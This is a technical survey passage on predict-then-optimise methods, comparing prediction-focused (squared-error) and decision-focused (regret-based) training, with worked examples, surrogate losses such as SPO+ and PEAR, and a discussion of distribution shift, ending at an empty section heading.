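# Decision-Focused and Prediction-Focused Training Under Distribution Shift

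## What are the two ways of training a predictor that feeds a decision?

Many routine decisions are made in two steps. A statistical model first predicts unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or this afternoon's travel times. An optimisation solver then picks the decision that would be best if those predictions were right. Operations researchers call this predict-then-optimise, and it is used in delivery routing, stock ordering, power scheduling and portfolio selection.

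Prediction-focused training fits the model to past outcomes as closely as possible, usually by minimising squared error, and uses the solver only after the fitting is over. Decision-focused training runs the solver during training and adjusts the model so that the resulting decisions are good. With a perfect model the two methods would be equivalent, because perfect predictions also give the best decisions. Real models make errors, and the two methods distribute those errors differently across the predictions.

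### From features to costs

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, use the example of vehicle routes that a planner works out several times a day. In the notation of Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, the planning goes as follows:

- The planner observes features $x$: current traffic, the weather, whether it is a holiday.
- The travel times form a vector $c$, with one entry for each stretch of road. Nobody knows $c$ when the vans leave.
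- A model $h$ turns the features into a prediction $h(x)$ of $c$.
- The solver finds the decision $w^*(h(x))$, which is the route $w$ with the lowest predicted cost $h(x)^\top w$ among the permitted routes $S$. (The vector $w$ has a 1 for each stretch of road on the route and a 0 for every other, so the product adds up the travel times along the way.)
- The vans drive, and the realised cost is $c^\top w^*(h(x))$.

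So the prediction chooses the route, but the true travel times set the bill.

Cost in this set-up is linear in the unknown $c$, so the expected cost of a route depends only on the average travel times given the features, $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$. A model that predicts those averages exactly therefore yields the best possible decisions from $x$. Other decision problems lack this property. For example, a shop that pays 1 for each item and loses 4 for each sale it misses should stock up to the 75th percentile of demand, by the standard formula that Liu derives. If it ordered the average demand instead, it would usually stock too little, even if its forecast of that average were perfect. Most of the theory concerns the linear case.

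### Squared error and regret

Both methods start from $n$ past cases $(x_i, c_i)$ and a model class $\mathcal{H}$, meaning the set of functions among which training may choose (all straight lines, for instance). Prediction-focused training minimises the mean squared error, or MSE:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h(x_i) - c_i \rVert^2$$

The solver does not appear in this formula at all. Decision-focused training aims instead at low regret, the true cost of the decision taken minus the true cost of the best decision:

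$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ c_i^\top w^*(h(x_i)) - c_i^\top w^*(c_i) \right]$$

The second term does not depend on $h$, so minimising regret is the same as minimising realised cost. Training usually minimises a smoother surrogate loss, because regret gives no useful gradient.

Raw regret is measured in each problem's own units, such as minutes or pounds, so it is hard to compare across problems. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore report normalised regret, which is the total regret over a test set divided by the total cost of the best decisions on the same set. A value of 0.02 means that the decisions cost 2% more in total than the best decisions in hindsight. The ratio only makes sense if the denominator is positive and not close to zero.

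Hindsight is a harsh standard, though. If an accident blocks the road that is normally faster, even an exact forecast of the average travel time leads to regret. Liu gives an identity that separates bad luck from bad prediction. Write $\mu$ for the true average cost given the features, $R(\hat{c})$ for the expected regret of a prediction $\hat{c}$, and $\ell(\hat{c}, \mu)$ for the regret that $\hat{c}$ would incur if the realised cost were exactly $\mu$. Then

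$$R(\hat{c}) - R(\mu) = \ell(\hat{c}, \mu).$$

No model can remove the term $R(\mu)$. It is the same for every predictor, so we can compare two predictors using average costs and ignore the noise.

### Two roads

Liu illustrates the gap between fit and decision quality with a choice between two roads. The calculation can be done by hand if the cost curve is a simple parabola. One road always costs 1. The other costs $x^2$ on average, where $x$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2 and might measure how bad the weather is. The best rule is to take the second road when $x < 1$ and the first otherwise, which gives an average cost of 2/3.

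Suppose the predictor of the second road's cost has to be a straight line. Least squares gives it a slope of $\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2)/\mathrm{Var}(x) = (2/3)/(1/3) = 2$. The average of $x^2$ is 4/3 and the average of $x$ is 1, so the intercept is $4/3 - 2 = -2/3$. The line $2x - 2/3$ fits the parabola decently, but it reaches 1 at $x = 5/6$, and the solver therefore abandons the second road too early. Whenever $x$ lies between 5/6 and 1, the driver pays 1 for a trip that would have cost $x^2$. The expected regret is

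$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{5/6}^{1} (1 - x^2)\,dx = \frac{17}{1296} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 2% of the best achievable cost.

Lowering the line by $1/3$, to $2x - 1$, more than doubles the squared error but reduces the regret to zero. Any rising line that equals 1 at $x = 1$ has zero regret, however badly it fits elsewhere. For example, the line $10x - 9$ is an absurd forecast, since it predicts a cost of $-9$ in the best weather, but a driver who uses it still takes the right road every time.

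| Predicted cost of the second road | MSE against $x^2$ | Switches roads at | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x - 2/3$ (least squares) | 0.089 | $x = 5/6$ | 0.013 |
| $2x - 1$ | 0.2 | $x = 1$ | 0 |
| $10x - 9$ | 21.5 | $x = 1$ | 0 |
| $4/3$ (best constant) | 1.42 | never | 0.333 |

The constant in the last row has a much lower squared error than $10x - 9$ but by far the worst regret of the four, because a driver who relies on it takes the fixed-cost road in all weather. Squared error weights misses of the same size equally at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, but the decision depends only on which side of 1 the prediction falls.

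Elmachtoub and Grigas gave a similar example with 20 data points and two uncertain roads. Their least-squares lines followed the data closely but crossed far from the correct switching point. The lines they fitted to minimize regret looked nothing like the data but led to no wrong choices on the training set. They also noted that many pairs of lines do equally well, because the lines only need to cross between $x = 0.8$ and $x = 0.9$.

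The example does not show that decision-focused training is better in general, for two reasons. First, the loss from least squares is small, because its line leads to the wrong choice of road on only one day in twelve. Second, achieving zero regret does not determine the line's slope, which is harmless only while the other road's cost stays at 1.

The straight line is also the wrong shape. If the model class included parabolas, least squares with enough data would recover $x^2$, switch roads at exactly 1 and have no regret either. A model class is well-specified if it contains the true relation between inputs and outcomes, and misspecified if it does not. When costs are linear, the decision depends only on the average cost, so the class only has to contain $\mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$. For the shop choosing its stock, the class may have to contain the whole distribution of demand. *The Bias-Variance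 Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) treats exact specification as very rare in practice, and analyzes the degree of misspecification rather than only whether it exists.

### Where the idea came from

The current literature goes back mainly to three papers. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, trained forecasting models through the solver on problems of stock ordering, power generation and battery storage. They named a 1997 paper by Yoshua Bengio as their forerunner. Bengio had trained a neural network to predict financial prices and tuned it on the returns of the trading strategy that used the predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas, working at the same time on problems with linear costs, formalized regret as a loss function and derived a convex surrogate for it, SPO+. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions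 Pipeline*, extended the approach to combinatorial problems, where the decision is a discrete choice such as which applicant gets which flat, and called it decision-focused learning. They argued that every model fitted to a hard task makes errors, and that training on accuracy alone determines where those errors fall without regard to the decision.

Both approaches have since acquired other names. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) contrasts integrated with sequential learning and optimisation, and lists smart predict-then-optimise, task-based learning and end-to-end learning as other names for the integrated approach. Statisticians who fit whole distributions tend to call much the same pair estimate-then-optimise and integrated estimation-optimisation. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused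 Learning*, later coined "prediction-focused learning" for what Wilder and colleagues had called the two-stage approach. "Predict-then-optimise" has two meanings. Mandi and colleagues use it for the problem, however the model is trained, while *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) reserves it for the prediction-focused method. The first usage is more convenient for comparing the two methods.

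### Four kinds of shift

Most of this work assumes that future data will resemble the training data. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) notes this about optimisation with features in general. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) notes it about decision-focused learning, where earlier studies used a fixed batch of data and an objective that never changed. Once a model is in use, the data or the objective can change.

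The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors as $P(x, c) = P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$, and either factor can change without the other. Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(c \mid x)$ stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the controller receives lane counts that were rare in training, but a given count still leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

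Under conditional shift, the second factor changes. The same count of waiting vehicles is now followed by very different traffic at the junction over the next few minutes, perhaps because drivers have begun to arrive from another direction. Much of the machine-learning literature calls this concept shift. It is the harder of the two shifts for any predictor, because a relation the predictor learned correctly in training no longer holds.

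Support shift means that deployment brings inputs or outcomes that had zero probability in training, such as the first snowfall in a city whose travel records cover only mild winters. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the region where it puts any probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the division into covariate and conditional shift fails in this case. The training distribution determines $P(c \mid x)$ only where training inputs can occur. Outside that region, any choice of $P(c \mid x)$ is consistent with the training distribution, so whether the relation "stayed the same" has no definite answer. In the two-road example, records with $x$ between 0 and 2 do not determine the second road's cost at $x = 3$. The parabola extrapolates to 9 and the least-squares line to 5.33. To address this, Chen and Xia match the deployment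 inputs to nearby training inputs and measure how far the outcomes differ across the matched pairs.

In decision-problem shift, the data stay the same but the constraints, prices or objective change. For example, a delivery firm might cut its drivers' maximum workday from ten hours to eight. Traffic stays the same, but some routes are no longer allowed. A decision-focused model learned which errors were harmless under the old constraints, so the change could hurt it more than a model trained on squared error, which never used them. However, *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) reports that the gains of its decision-focused method persisted when the constraints changed.

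Neither method is always better, even without a distribution shift. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* that decision-focused training has lower regret, in the dominant terms, when the model is misspecified, and that prediction-focused training can have lower regret when the model is nearly well-specified. Under a shift, the method that is better in the training conditions can be worse in the conditions where the predictor is used.

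To put the question precisely, let $P$ be the training distribution and $S$ the decision problem during training, and let $Q$ and $T$ be their counterparts at deployment. Train two predictors from the same class $\mathcal{H}$ on the same data, $h_{\text{MSE}}$ on squared error and $h_{\text{DFL}}$ on regret under $S$. Score each by its expected regret at deployment,

$$R_{Q,T}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q}\left[ c^\top w_T^*(h(x)) - c^\top w_T^*(c) \right],$$

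where $w_T^*$ is the solver for the new problem. For which model classes, which decision problems and which shifts from $(P, S)$ to $(Q, T)$ is $R_{Q,T}(h_{\text{DFL}})$ the smaller of the two, and for which is $R_{Q,T}(h_{\text{MSE}})$?

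## How does a model learn from decision regret, and which errors does it ignore?

The driver with two roads needed only a forecast on the correct side of 1. In problems with many roads, items or machines, that threshold becomes a set of boundaries in the space of cost vectors.

### Cones of cost vectors

Suppose the permitted decisions form a bounded polyhedron $S$, as they do in most linear programmes. A linear cost always reaches its minimum at a corner of $S$, and $S$ has finitely many corners, $w_{(1)}, \dots, w_{(m)}$. Liu assigns to each corner the set of cost vectors that make it optimal:

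$$N_j = \{\, c : c^\top w_{(j)} \le c^\top w \ \text{ for every } w \in S \,\}.$$

Each $N_j$ is a cone, because multiplying all costs by the same positive number does not change which decision has the lowest cost. The cones fill the space and meet only at their boundaries, where two or more corners tie. Problems with whole-number decisions, such as choosing which items to pack, have the same structure, with a finite list of possible decisions in place of the corners.

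A prediction affects the decision only through the cone it lands in. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues illustrate this with a bag that has room for only one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. The boundary between the two cones is the line where the predicted values are equal. The forecasts (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 2) both have a squared error of 1, but the first leads to the right item and the second to the wrong one, at a loss of 0.5. The forecast (0.5, 3) has a squared error of 4 but still leads to the right item.

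Learning from regret is therefore closer to classification than to regression. The model has to put each case in the right cone, and the loss for a mistake is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best one. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that if the cost is a single number equal to $+1$ or $-1$ and the decision lies between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, regret is exactly the 0–1 loss of binary classification, which counts wrong labels.

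### Scale, and a bound from prediction error

Write the regret of a single prediction as $\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$. Since the cones extend outwards from the origin,

$$\ell(\alpha \hat c, c) = \ell(\hat c, c) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0.$$

A model that forecasts every travel time at ten times its true value has zero regret. Multiplying all the forecasts by the same positive number leaves regret unchanged, which causes trouble for several of the training methods below. When all predicted costs are zero, every decision ties. Elmachtoub and Grigas define regret using the worst of the tied decisions, because otherwise a model could bring its training loss to zero by predicting zero everywhere.

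Regret can be zero when the prediction error is large, but it cannot be large when the prediction error is small. Let $D$ be the diameter of $S$, the greatest distance between two permitted decisions. Then

$$0 \le \ell(\hat c, c) \le D\,\lVert \hat c - c \rVert.$$

Liu's proof takes a few lines. Add and subtract $\hat c$:

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = (c - \hat c)^\top \big(w^*(\hat c) - w^*(c)\big) + \hat c^\top \big(w^*(\hat c) - w^*(c)\big).$$

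The last term is at most zero, because $w^*(\hat c)$ has the lowest objective value under $\hat c$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remaining term is at most $\lVert \hat c - c \rVert$ times the distance between the two decisions, and that distance is at most $D$.

The bound also holds with the true average cost $\mu$ in place of $c$. By the identity from the introduction, the regret that a better model could avoid is $\ell(\hat c, \mu)$, which is at most $D\lVert \hat c - \mu \rVert$. Prediction-focused training therefore leads to nearly optimal decisions if the forecast gets close enough to the average costs. The bound can be loose. In the example with two items, $D = \sqrt 2$ and both forecasts have an error of 1, so the bound on each regret is about 1.41. The actual regrets are 0 and 0.5.

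### Why regret gives no useful gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For a model with parameters $\theta$, the chain rule splits the gradient of regret into three factors:

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{d\ell}{dw^*}\cdot\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}\cdot\frac{d\hat c}{d\theta}.$$

The product is zero or undefined because of its middle factor, the derivative of the decision with respect to the prediction. Inside a cone, a small change in the prediction does not change the decision, so this derivative is zero. On a boundary, the decision jumps, so the derivative does not exist.

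More data does not remove the zero gradient. Liu notes that expected regret, averaged over all the costs $c$ that might occur, still has zero gradient almost everywhere, because its jumps depend on where the prediction $\hat c$ lies and not on the noise in $c$. Regret on a finite training set is a sum of such step functions, so it is also a step function. Searching over the steps directly is also hard. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that, because regret includes the 0–1 loss as a special case, minimising it can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

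*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-dimensional problem that makes the remedies easy to compare. The task is to choose the number $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes $yw$, where the true value of $y$ is 4. The right decision is $w = 0$, and any positive forecast of $y$ leads to it. Any negative forecast leads to $w = 1$ and a regret of 4, whether the forecast is $-0.01$ or $-9$, so the gradient of regret is zero for a model that starts with a forecast of $-9$.

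### SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas's surrogate replaces regret with a convex function that lies above it:

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top w \;+\; 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) \;-\; c^\top w^*(c).$$

It is convex in $\hat c$ because the maximum of a collection of linear functions is convex and the other terms are linear or constant. To see that it bounds regret, put the particular decision $w^*(\hat c)$ into the maximum. This can only lower the value, and what remains is

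$$\ell(\hat c, c) + 2\big[\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)\big].$$

The bracket is never negative, again because $w^*(\hat c)$ is the cheapest decision under $\hat c$.

The factor 2 comes from how Elmachtoub and Grigas derive the loss. They first write regret with an arbitrary multiplier $\alpha$ on the prediction, in a form that becomes exact as $\alpha$ grows. One term, the lowest predicted cost, still makes this form non-convex, so they fix $\alpha = 2$ and replace that term with a linear approximation.

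A subgradient (the substitute for a gradient at the kinks of a convex function) is

$$2\big(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\big),$$

and computing it takes one call to the solver for each training case. The vector $2\hat c - c$ equals $c + 2(\hat c - c)$, which is the true cost plus twice the prediction error. So SPO+ stops correcting a forecast once the solver would make the right choice even if the error were twice as large. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues give the example of choosing between items worth 5 and 10. SPO+ continues to push until the predicted gap is at least 2.5, half the true gap. Unlike regret, SPO+ therefore does depend on the scale of the forecasts, since it demands a margin in the units of the true costs.

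Does minimising SPO+ also minimise regret? Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that it does, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, under four conditions on the costs at a given $x$:

- The costs have a probability density that is positive everywhere.
- The distribution is symmetric about its mean $\mu$.
- The mean has a unique best decision.
- $S$ contains more than one decision.

The unique minimiser is then $\mu$. Setting the average subgradient to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[w^*(c)] = \mathbb{E}[w^*(2\hat c - c)]$. If the costs are symmetric about $\mu$, then $2\mu - c$ has the same distribution as $c$, so $\hat c = \mu$ satisfies this equation.

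Without symmetry the result can fail badly. In one of their counterexamples, the permitted decisions form the unit square, and the pair of costs falls in each quadrant of the plane with probability 1/4. The costs average (9, 9) in the positive quadrant and (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) in the other three. The overall mean is (2, 2), so the best decision is (0, 0). But the forecast that minimises SPO+ is also (0, 0), and under that forecast all decisions tie. The subgradient is a difference between two decisions, and at this forecast it depends only on which quadrant the costs fall in, so large costs have no more influence than small ones. Travel times with rare but very long jams are also skewed, so the symmetry condition excludes some realistic cases.

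Squared error does not require a symmetry assumption, because its minimiser is always the mean. SPO+ therefore has no advantage over least squares when the model class is unrestricted and data are unlimited, so any advantage must come from restricted models or limited data. Elmachtoub and Grigas also say that neither loss is better a priori.

### Smoothing the solver or adding noise

Other methods keep regret as the loss but change the solver during training, so that the decision changes gradually with the predicted costs. Wilder and colleagues added a quadratic term to the predicted cost. If the term is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, the solution is the point of $S$ closest to $-\hat c/\lambda$, which varies continuously with $\hat c$. After training, the planner solves the original problem without the added term.

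In the one-dimensional example, the smoothed decision is $-\hat y/\lambda$ for forecasts between $-\lambda$ and 0. Below $-\lambda$ it is still 1, and the gradient is still zero. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues also found zero gradients in larger problems, where the task was to pick the most valuable of up to 100 items and the predicted values were whole numbers in random order. The gradient of regret was zero for every $\lambda$ below 1, because the two highest predicted values differ by 1 and weaker smoothing than that leaves the solution at a corner. With $\lambda$ above 1 a gradient appeared, but the smoothed solution also began to differ from the true one, so the model was trained for a different problem.

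They recommend using a surrogate even with a smoothed solver. One of their candidates is a contrastive loss, whose simplest form is $\hat c^\top w^*(c) - \hat c^\top w^*(\hat c)$. This is how much more the truly best decision costs than the chosen one under the predicted costs. With an ordinary solver, its gradient disappears as soon as the forecast crosses the boundary, so training would stop correcting predicted values of 8 and 8.01 for the items worth 5 and 10. A smoothed solver adds a term that pushes forecasts away from the boundary.

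Perturbation methods change the solver's input but not the solver itself. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues' survey describes one called differentiation of black-box solvers, which calls the solver at $\hat c$ and again at $\hat c + \delta c$, and uses the difference between the two decisions as the gradient. With $c = 4$, a forecast of $-3$ and $\delta = 1$, the second call is at $-3 + 4 = 1$. The decision changes from 1 to 0, which gives a gradient of $-1$, so training raises the forecast. With $\delta = 0.5$, the second call is at $-1$, the decision stays the same and the gradient is zero. Other methods add random noise to $\hat c$ many times and average the resulting decisions. The average changes smoothly with $\hat c$, but the estimate of its gradient is erratic when there is little noise.

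The effect of a perturbation depends on its size relative to the forecast. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (Spitzer and Sanson, 2026) defines the stability radius of a cost vector as the distance it can move before the optimal decision changes, and shows that this radius grows in proportion to the vector. The user fixes the perturbation before training, but the forecasts can grow or shrink during training. If they grow from $-3$ to $-30$, a $\delta$ of 1 no longer changes the decision. If they shrink to almost nothing, the perturbation alone determines the decision, and the gradient can point the wrong way. Spitzer and Sanson regularise the predicted cost vectors to control their scale, and report that this makes training more reliable.

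The table below gives the slope of each loss in the one-dimensional example. A negative slope means that gradient descent raises the forecast.

| Training loss | Forecast $-9$ | Forecast $-3$ | Forecast 1 | Forecast 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $-26$ | $-14$ | $-6$ | 12 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPO+ | $-2$ | $-2$ | $-2$ | 0 |
| Contrastive loss, ordinary solver | $-1$ | $-1$ | 0 | 0 |
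| Regret with quadratic smoothing, $\lambda = 6$ | 0 | $-0.67$ | 0 | 0 |
| Regret averaged over Gaussian noise, standard deviation 3 | $-0.006$ | $-0.32$ | $-0.50$ | $-0.002$ |

Only squared error moves the harmless forecast of 10 back down towards 4. The decision-focused losses change it very little or not at all.

The losses also differ in how much information they use from the costs observed in training. The contrastive loss with an ordinary solver and the Fenchel–Young loss use only the best decision, $w^*(c)$. The Fenchel–Young loss is a popular perturbation method whose gradient is $w^*(c)$ minus the average perturbed decision. Spitzer and Sanson call this learning by imitation, because the model copies the best decision without any information about the costs of the alternatives. SPO+ uses the sizes of the costs to set its margin, but a case with costs ten times as large does not get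 a gradient ten times as large. Smoothed regret weights each case by its true costs, but only where the smoothed decision changes with the predicted costs.

### Learned losses and learned solvers

A surrogate loss can also be learned from data. Liu describes locally optimised decision losses, which query the solver to fit a separate convex function to the regret around each training case. Liu also describes efficient global losses, which learn a single map from the features to the parameters of the loss so that cases can share information. A learned loss captures the aspects of regret that its fitted shape can express.

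Another approach is to replace the solver with a proxy, a neural network that learns to map costs to optimal decisions and is fast and differentiable by construction. Kotary, Di Vito and colleagues (2023), in *Predict-Then-Optimize by Proxy*, trained such proxies and used them in place of the solver during decision-focused training. The proxies worked well on the costs they had learned from. But as the predictor's parameters changed, its forecasts moved away from those costs, and the proxies' decisions quickly became worse. The proxies' gradients, which the predictor needed for its next update, also became unreliable. Normalising the forecasts first did not solve the problem.

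This is a covariate shift that arises entirely within training, since every update to the predictor changes the distribution of the proxy's inputs. Such a shift is likely because regret is scale-invariant, so a loss based on decisions does little to keep forecasts near realistic costs.

Kotary and colleagues drop the forecast and train one network to map features directly to decisions. In their experiments, this far outperformed the two-stage approach, and was competitive with differentiating through an exact solver when the relation between features and costs was complex. The network only approximates the optimisation, so it introduces errors of its own, and its decisions may need repair if they violate a constraint. It also produces no forecast that a planner could inspect or pass to a different solver.

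### The regret gradient as a filtered prediction error

The zero gradient is a feature of linear objectives. If the objective is curved, as in a portfolio problem with a penalty for risk, the best decision can move smoothly with the forecast, and regret has an informative gradient. Lee and colleagues derived a simple formula for it. Their decision problem is

$$w^*(\hat c) = \arg\min_w \; \phi(w) + \hat c^\top w \quad \text{subject to } Aw = b,\; Gw \le g,$$

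where $\phi$ is a known function. Regret now compares decisions by their total cost $\phi(w) + c^\top w$.

The formula rests on three assumptions. The function $\phi$ is strictly convex, with a positive definite matrix $H$ of second derivatives at the chosen decision. The active constraints, meaning those that hold with equality there, are linearly independent. And every active inequality has a positive multiplier, so that loosening it would lower the cost. A small enough change in the forecast then leaves the same constraints active. Stack their coefficients into a matrix $J$. The derivation has four steps:

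1. At the optimum there are multipliers $y$ with $\nabla\phi(w^*) + \hat c + J^\top y = 0$.
2. If the forecast changes by $d\hat c$, the decision changes by some $dw$ with $H\,dw + J^\top dy = -d\hat c$ and $J\,dw = 0$. Solving these equations gives $dw = -P\,d\hat c$, where
$$P = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J H^{-1}.$$
3. By the chain rule, the gradient of regret is $-P\,(\nabla\phi(w^*) + c)$.
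4. By step 1, $\nabla\phi(w^*) + c = -(\hat c - c) - J^\top y$. Multiplying out shows that $P J^\top = 0$, so the multipliers disappear.

The result is

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\ell(\hat c, c) = P\,(\hat c - c).$$

The gradient of half the squared error is $\hat c - c$. Both kinds of training therefore start from the same error vector, but decision-focused training applies $P$ to it before using it to update the model. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ enlarges the error in directions where the objective is flat and the decision moves easily, and shrinks it where the objective is steep. The rest of $P$ projects the result onto the feasible directions, those in which the decision can move without breaking an active constraint.

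Suppose a planner divides one unit of money between two options, with $\phi(w) = \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, so that $H$ is the identity. The true costs are (2, 4) and the forecasts are (5, 5), which makes the error (3, 1). With equal forecasts the planner splits the money evenly. The only active constraint is that the shares add up to one, so $J = (1 \;\; 1)$ and

$$P = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

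The error (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, $-1$). The shared part, (2, 2), adds 2 to the predicted cost of every possible split, so it cannot change the decision and does not contribute to the gradient. A descent step of size one moves the forecasts to (4, 6). Their difference is now correct, and the planner correctly puts everything into the first option. But the forecast for the second option has gone from 1 too high to 2 too high, whereas training on squared error would have lowered both forecasts.

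If the curvatures are $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead of 1, an error $(e_1, e_2)$ gives the gradient $\frac{e_1 - e_2}{h_1 + h_2}\,(1, -1)$. The curvatures change the gradient's length, but any error common to both components still cancels.

The same effect is less obvious in road networks. If a model overestimates the travel time on every road into a junction by two minutes and underestimates it on every road out by two minutes, the errors cancel for any route through the junction. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that adding any combination of the rows of $J$ to the forecast leaves the regret gradient unchanged, as long as the same constraints stay active.

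### From the formula to an algorithm

Lee and colleagues turned the formula into a training method, PEAR (short for "projected error as regret-gradient"). For each training case it works as follows:

1. Solve the decision problem with the forecast $\hat c$, and keep the decision and the multipliers.
2. Find the active constraints by comparing each constraint's slack with its multiplier, and form $J$.
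3. Compute $u = H^{-1}(\hat c - c)$ and solve $(J H^{-1} J^\top)\,v = J u$ for $v$.
4. Use $u - H^{-1}J^\top v$, which equals $P(\hat c - c)$, as the gradient.

The method requires less computation than general-purpose differentiable solvers because the linear system in step 3 has only as many unknowns as active constraints, and the method does not differentiate through the solver's iterations.

Linear programmes do not satisfy the assumptions, because they have no curvature. PEAR therefore adds the quadratic term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which sets $H = \lambda I$, and computes the exact gradient for this smoothed problem. The smoothed problem still has plateaus, because at a corner the active constraints prevent the decision from moving, and $P$ is zero. Even the planner with two options can reach a corner. With small steps, training would stop at forecasts of about (4.5, 5.5),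 where the first option already receives the whole unit, although the predicted gap is only half the true one.

To strengthen the signal in linear problems, Lee and colleagues put back some of the error that the projection removed. If $r$ is the retained part of the gradient and $n$ the removed part, PEAR uses

$$r + \beta\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert n\rVert}\,n,$$

with $\beta = 0.1$ in all their experiments. In the example with two options this would change the gradient from (1, $-1$) to (1.1, $-0.9$), a slight pull towards accurate forecasts. Since the added part is proportional to the length of $r$, it disappears where $r$ is exactly zero. The smoothing still has to be strong enough to keep at least some decisions away from the corners. In their benchmarks it evidently was, since PEAR had the lowest regret, or close to it, in every linear setting without a shift.

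### What the filter gains and what it discards

One of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks is a grid of 25 junctions and 40 roads. A route that enters a junction must also leave it, which gives 24 independent constraints. Prediction errors that are combinations of these constraints change the cost of every route by the same amount, so 24 of the 40 dimensions of the prediction error have no effect on the choice of route. Squared error gives all 40 equal weight. A linear model cannot get all 40 right when the true relationship is nonlinear, but decision-focused training lets it use its limited flexibility on the 16 that affect the choice.

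Errors that are harmless in the decision problem used for training can cause regret in another. The planner's forecasts of (4, 6) for true costs of (2, 4) are harmless while there are only two options. If a third option is added with a known cost of 3, the whole unit should still go to the first option, but the forecasts send it all to the third, and the regret is 1. The regret comes from the shared error of 2, which training had no reason to remove. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed the start and end of the routes after training, and training on squared error then gave the lowest regret.

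The filter also discards information about the costs. In the one-dimensional example, a model that forecasts 10 when the observed cost is 4 learns nothing from regret, because its decision was right. The same observation would improve a least-squares fit, and therefore its forecasts for other inputs, including some close to a boundary. If the model class is misspecified, ignoring such observations can help, because fitting them would worsen the fit where errors change the decision. If it is well-specified, every observation helps to find the true relation, which is why, according to Liu, decision-focused training can then learn more slowly than least squares.

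## What does theory say when test data match training data?

Decision-focused training learns more slowly than prediction-focused training, and how much this matters depends on the decision problem and on how wrong the model is. This section assumes that the training and test cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the decision problem stays the same.

### When the average is enough

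With a linear objective, the expected cost of a decision $w$ given the features is

$$\mathbb{E}[c^\top w \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]^\top w = \mu(x)^\top w.$$

Only the mean of $c$ affects which decision is best. Suppose one road takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, for an average of 24, and another road always takes 22. The second road is the better choice, although it is slower on most days. A forecaster who minimised absolute error would predict the first road's median, 20 minutes, so the driver would take that road and lose two minutes on average.

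Squared error aims at the right quantity, because it splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert c - h(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert c - \mu(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert h(x) - \mu(x)\rVert^2.$$

The first part is noise and does not depend on $h$, so minimising squared error means getting as close to $\mu$ as the model class allows. Since the expected cost of a decision depends only on $\mu$, regret also splits into a part that no model can remove and the regret measured against $\mu$. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, use only the second part and define regret as

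$$\text{Regret}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(x)^\top\big(w^*(h(x)) - w^*(\mu(x))\big)\right].$$

Together with the earlier bound on regret in terms of the diameter $D$ of the permitted set, this gives

$$\text{Regret}(h) \le D\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h(x) - \mu(x)\rVert \le D\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert h(x) - \mu(x)\rVert^2}.$$

If the model class contains $\mu$, least squares converges to $\mu$ and the regret goes to zero. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the squared distance to $\mu$ typically falls in proportion to $1/n$, so the regret bound falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data.

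### When the average gives the wrong order

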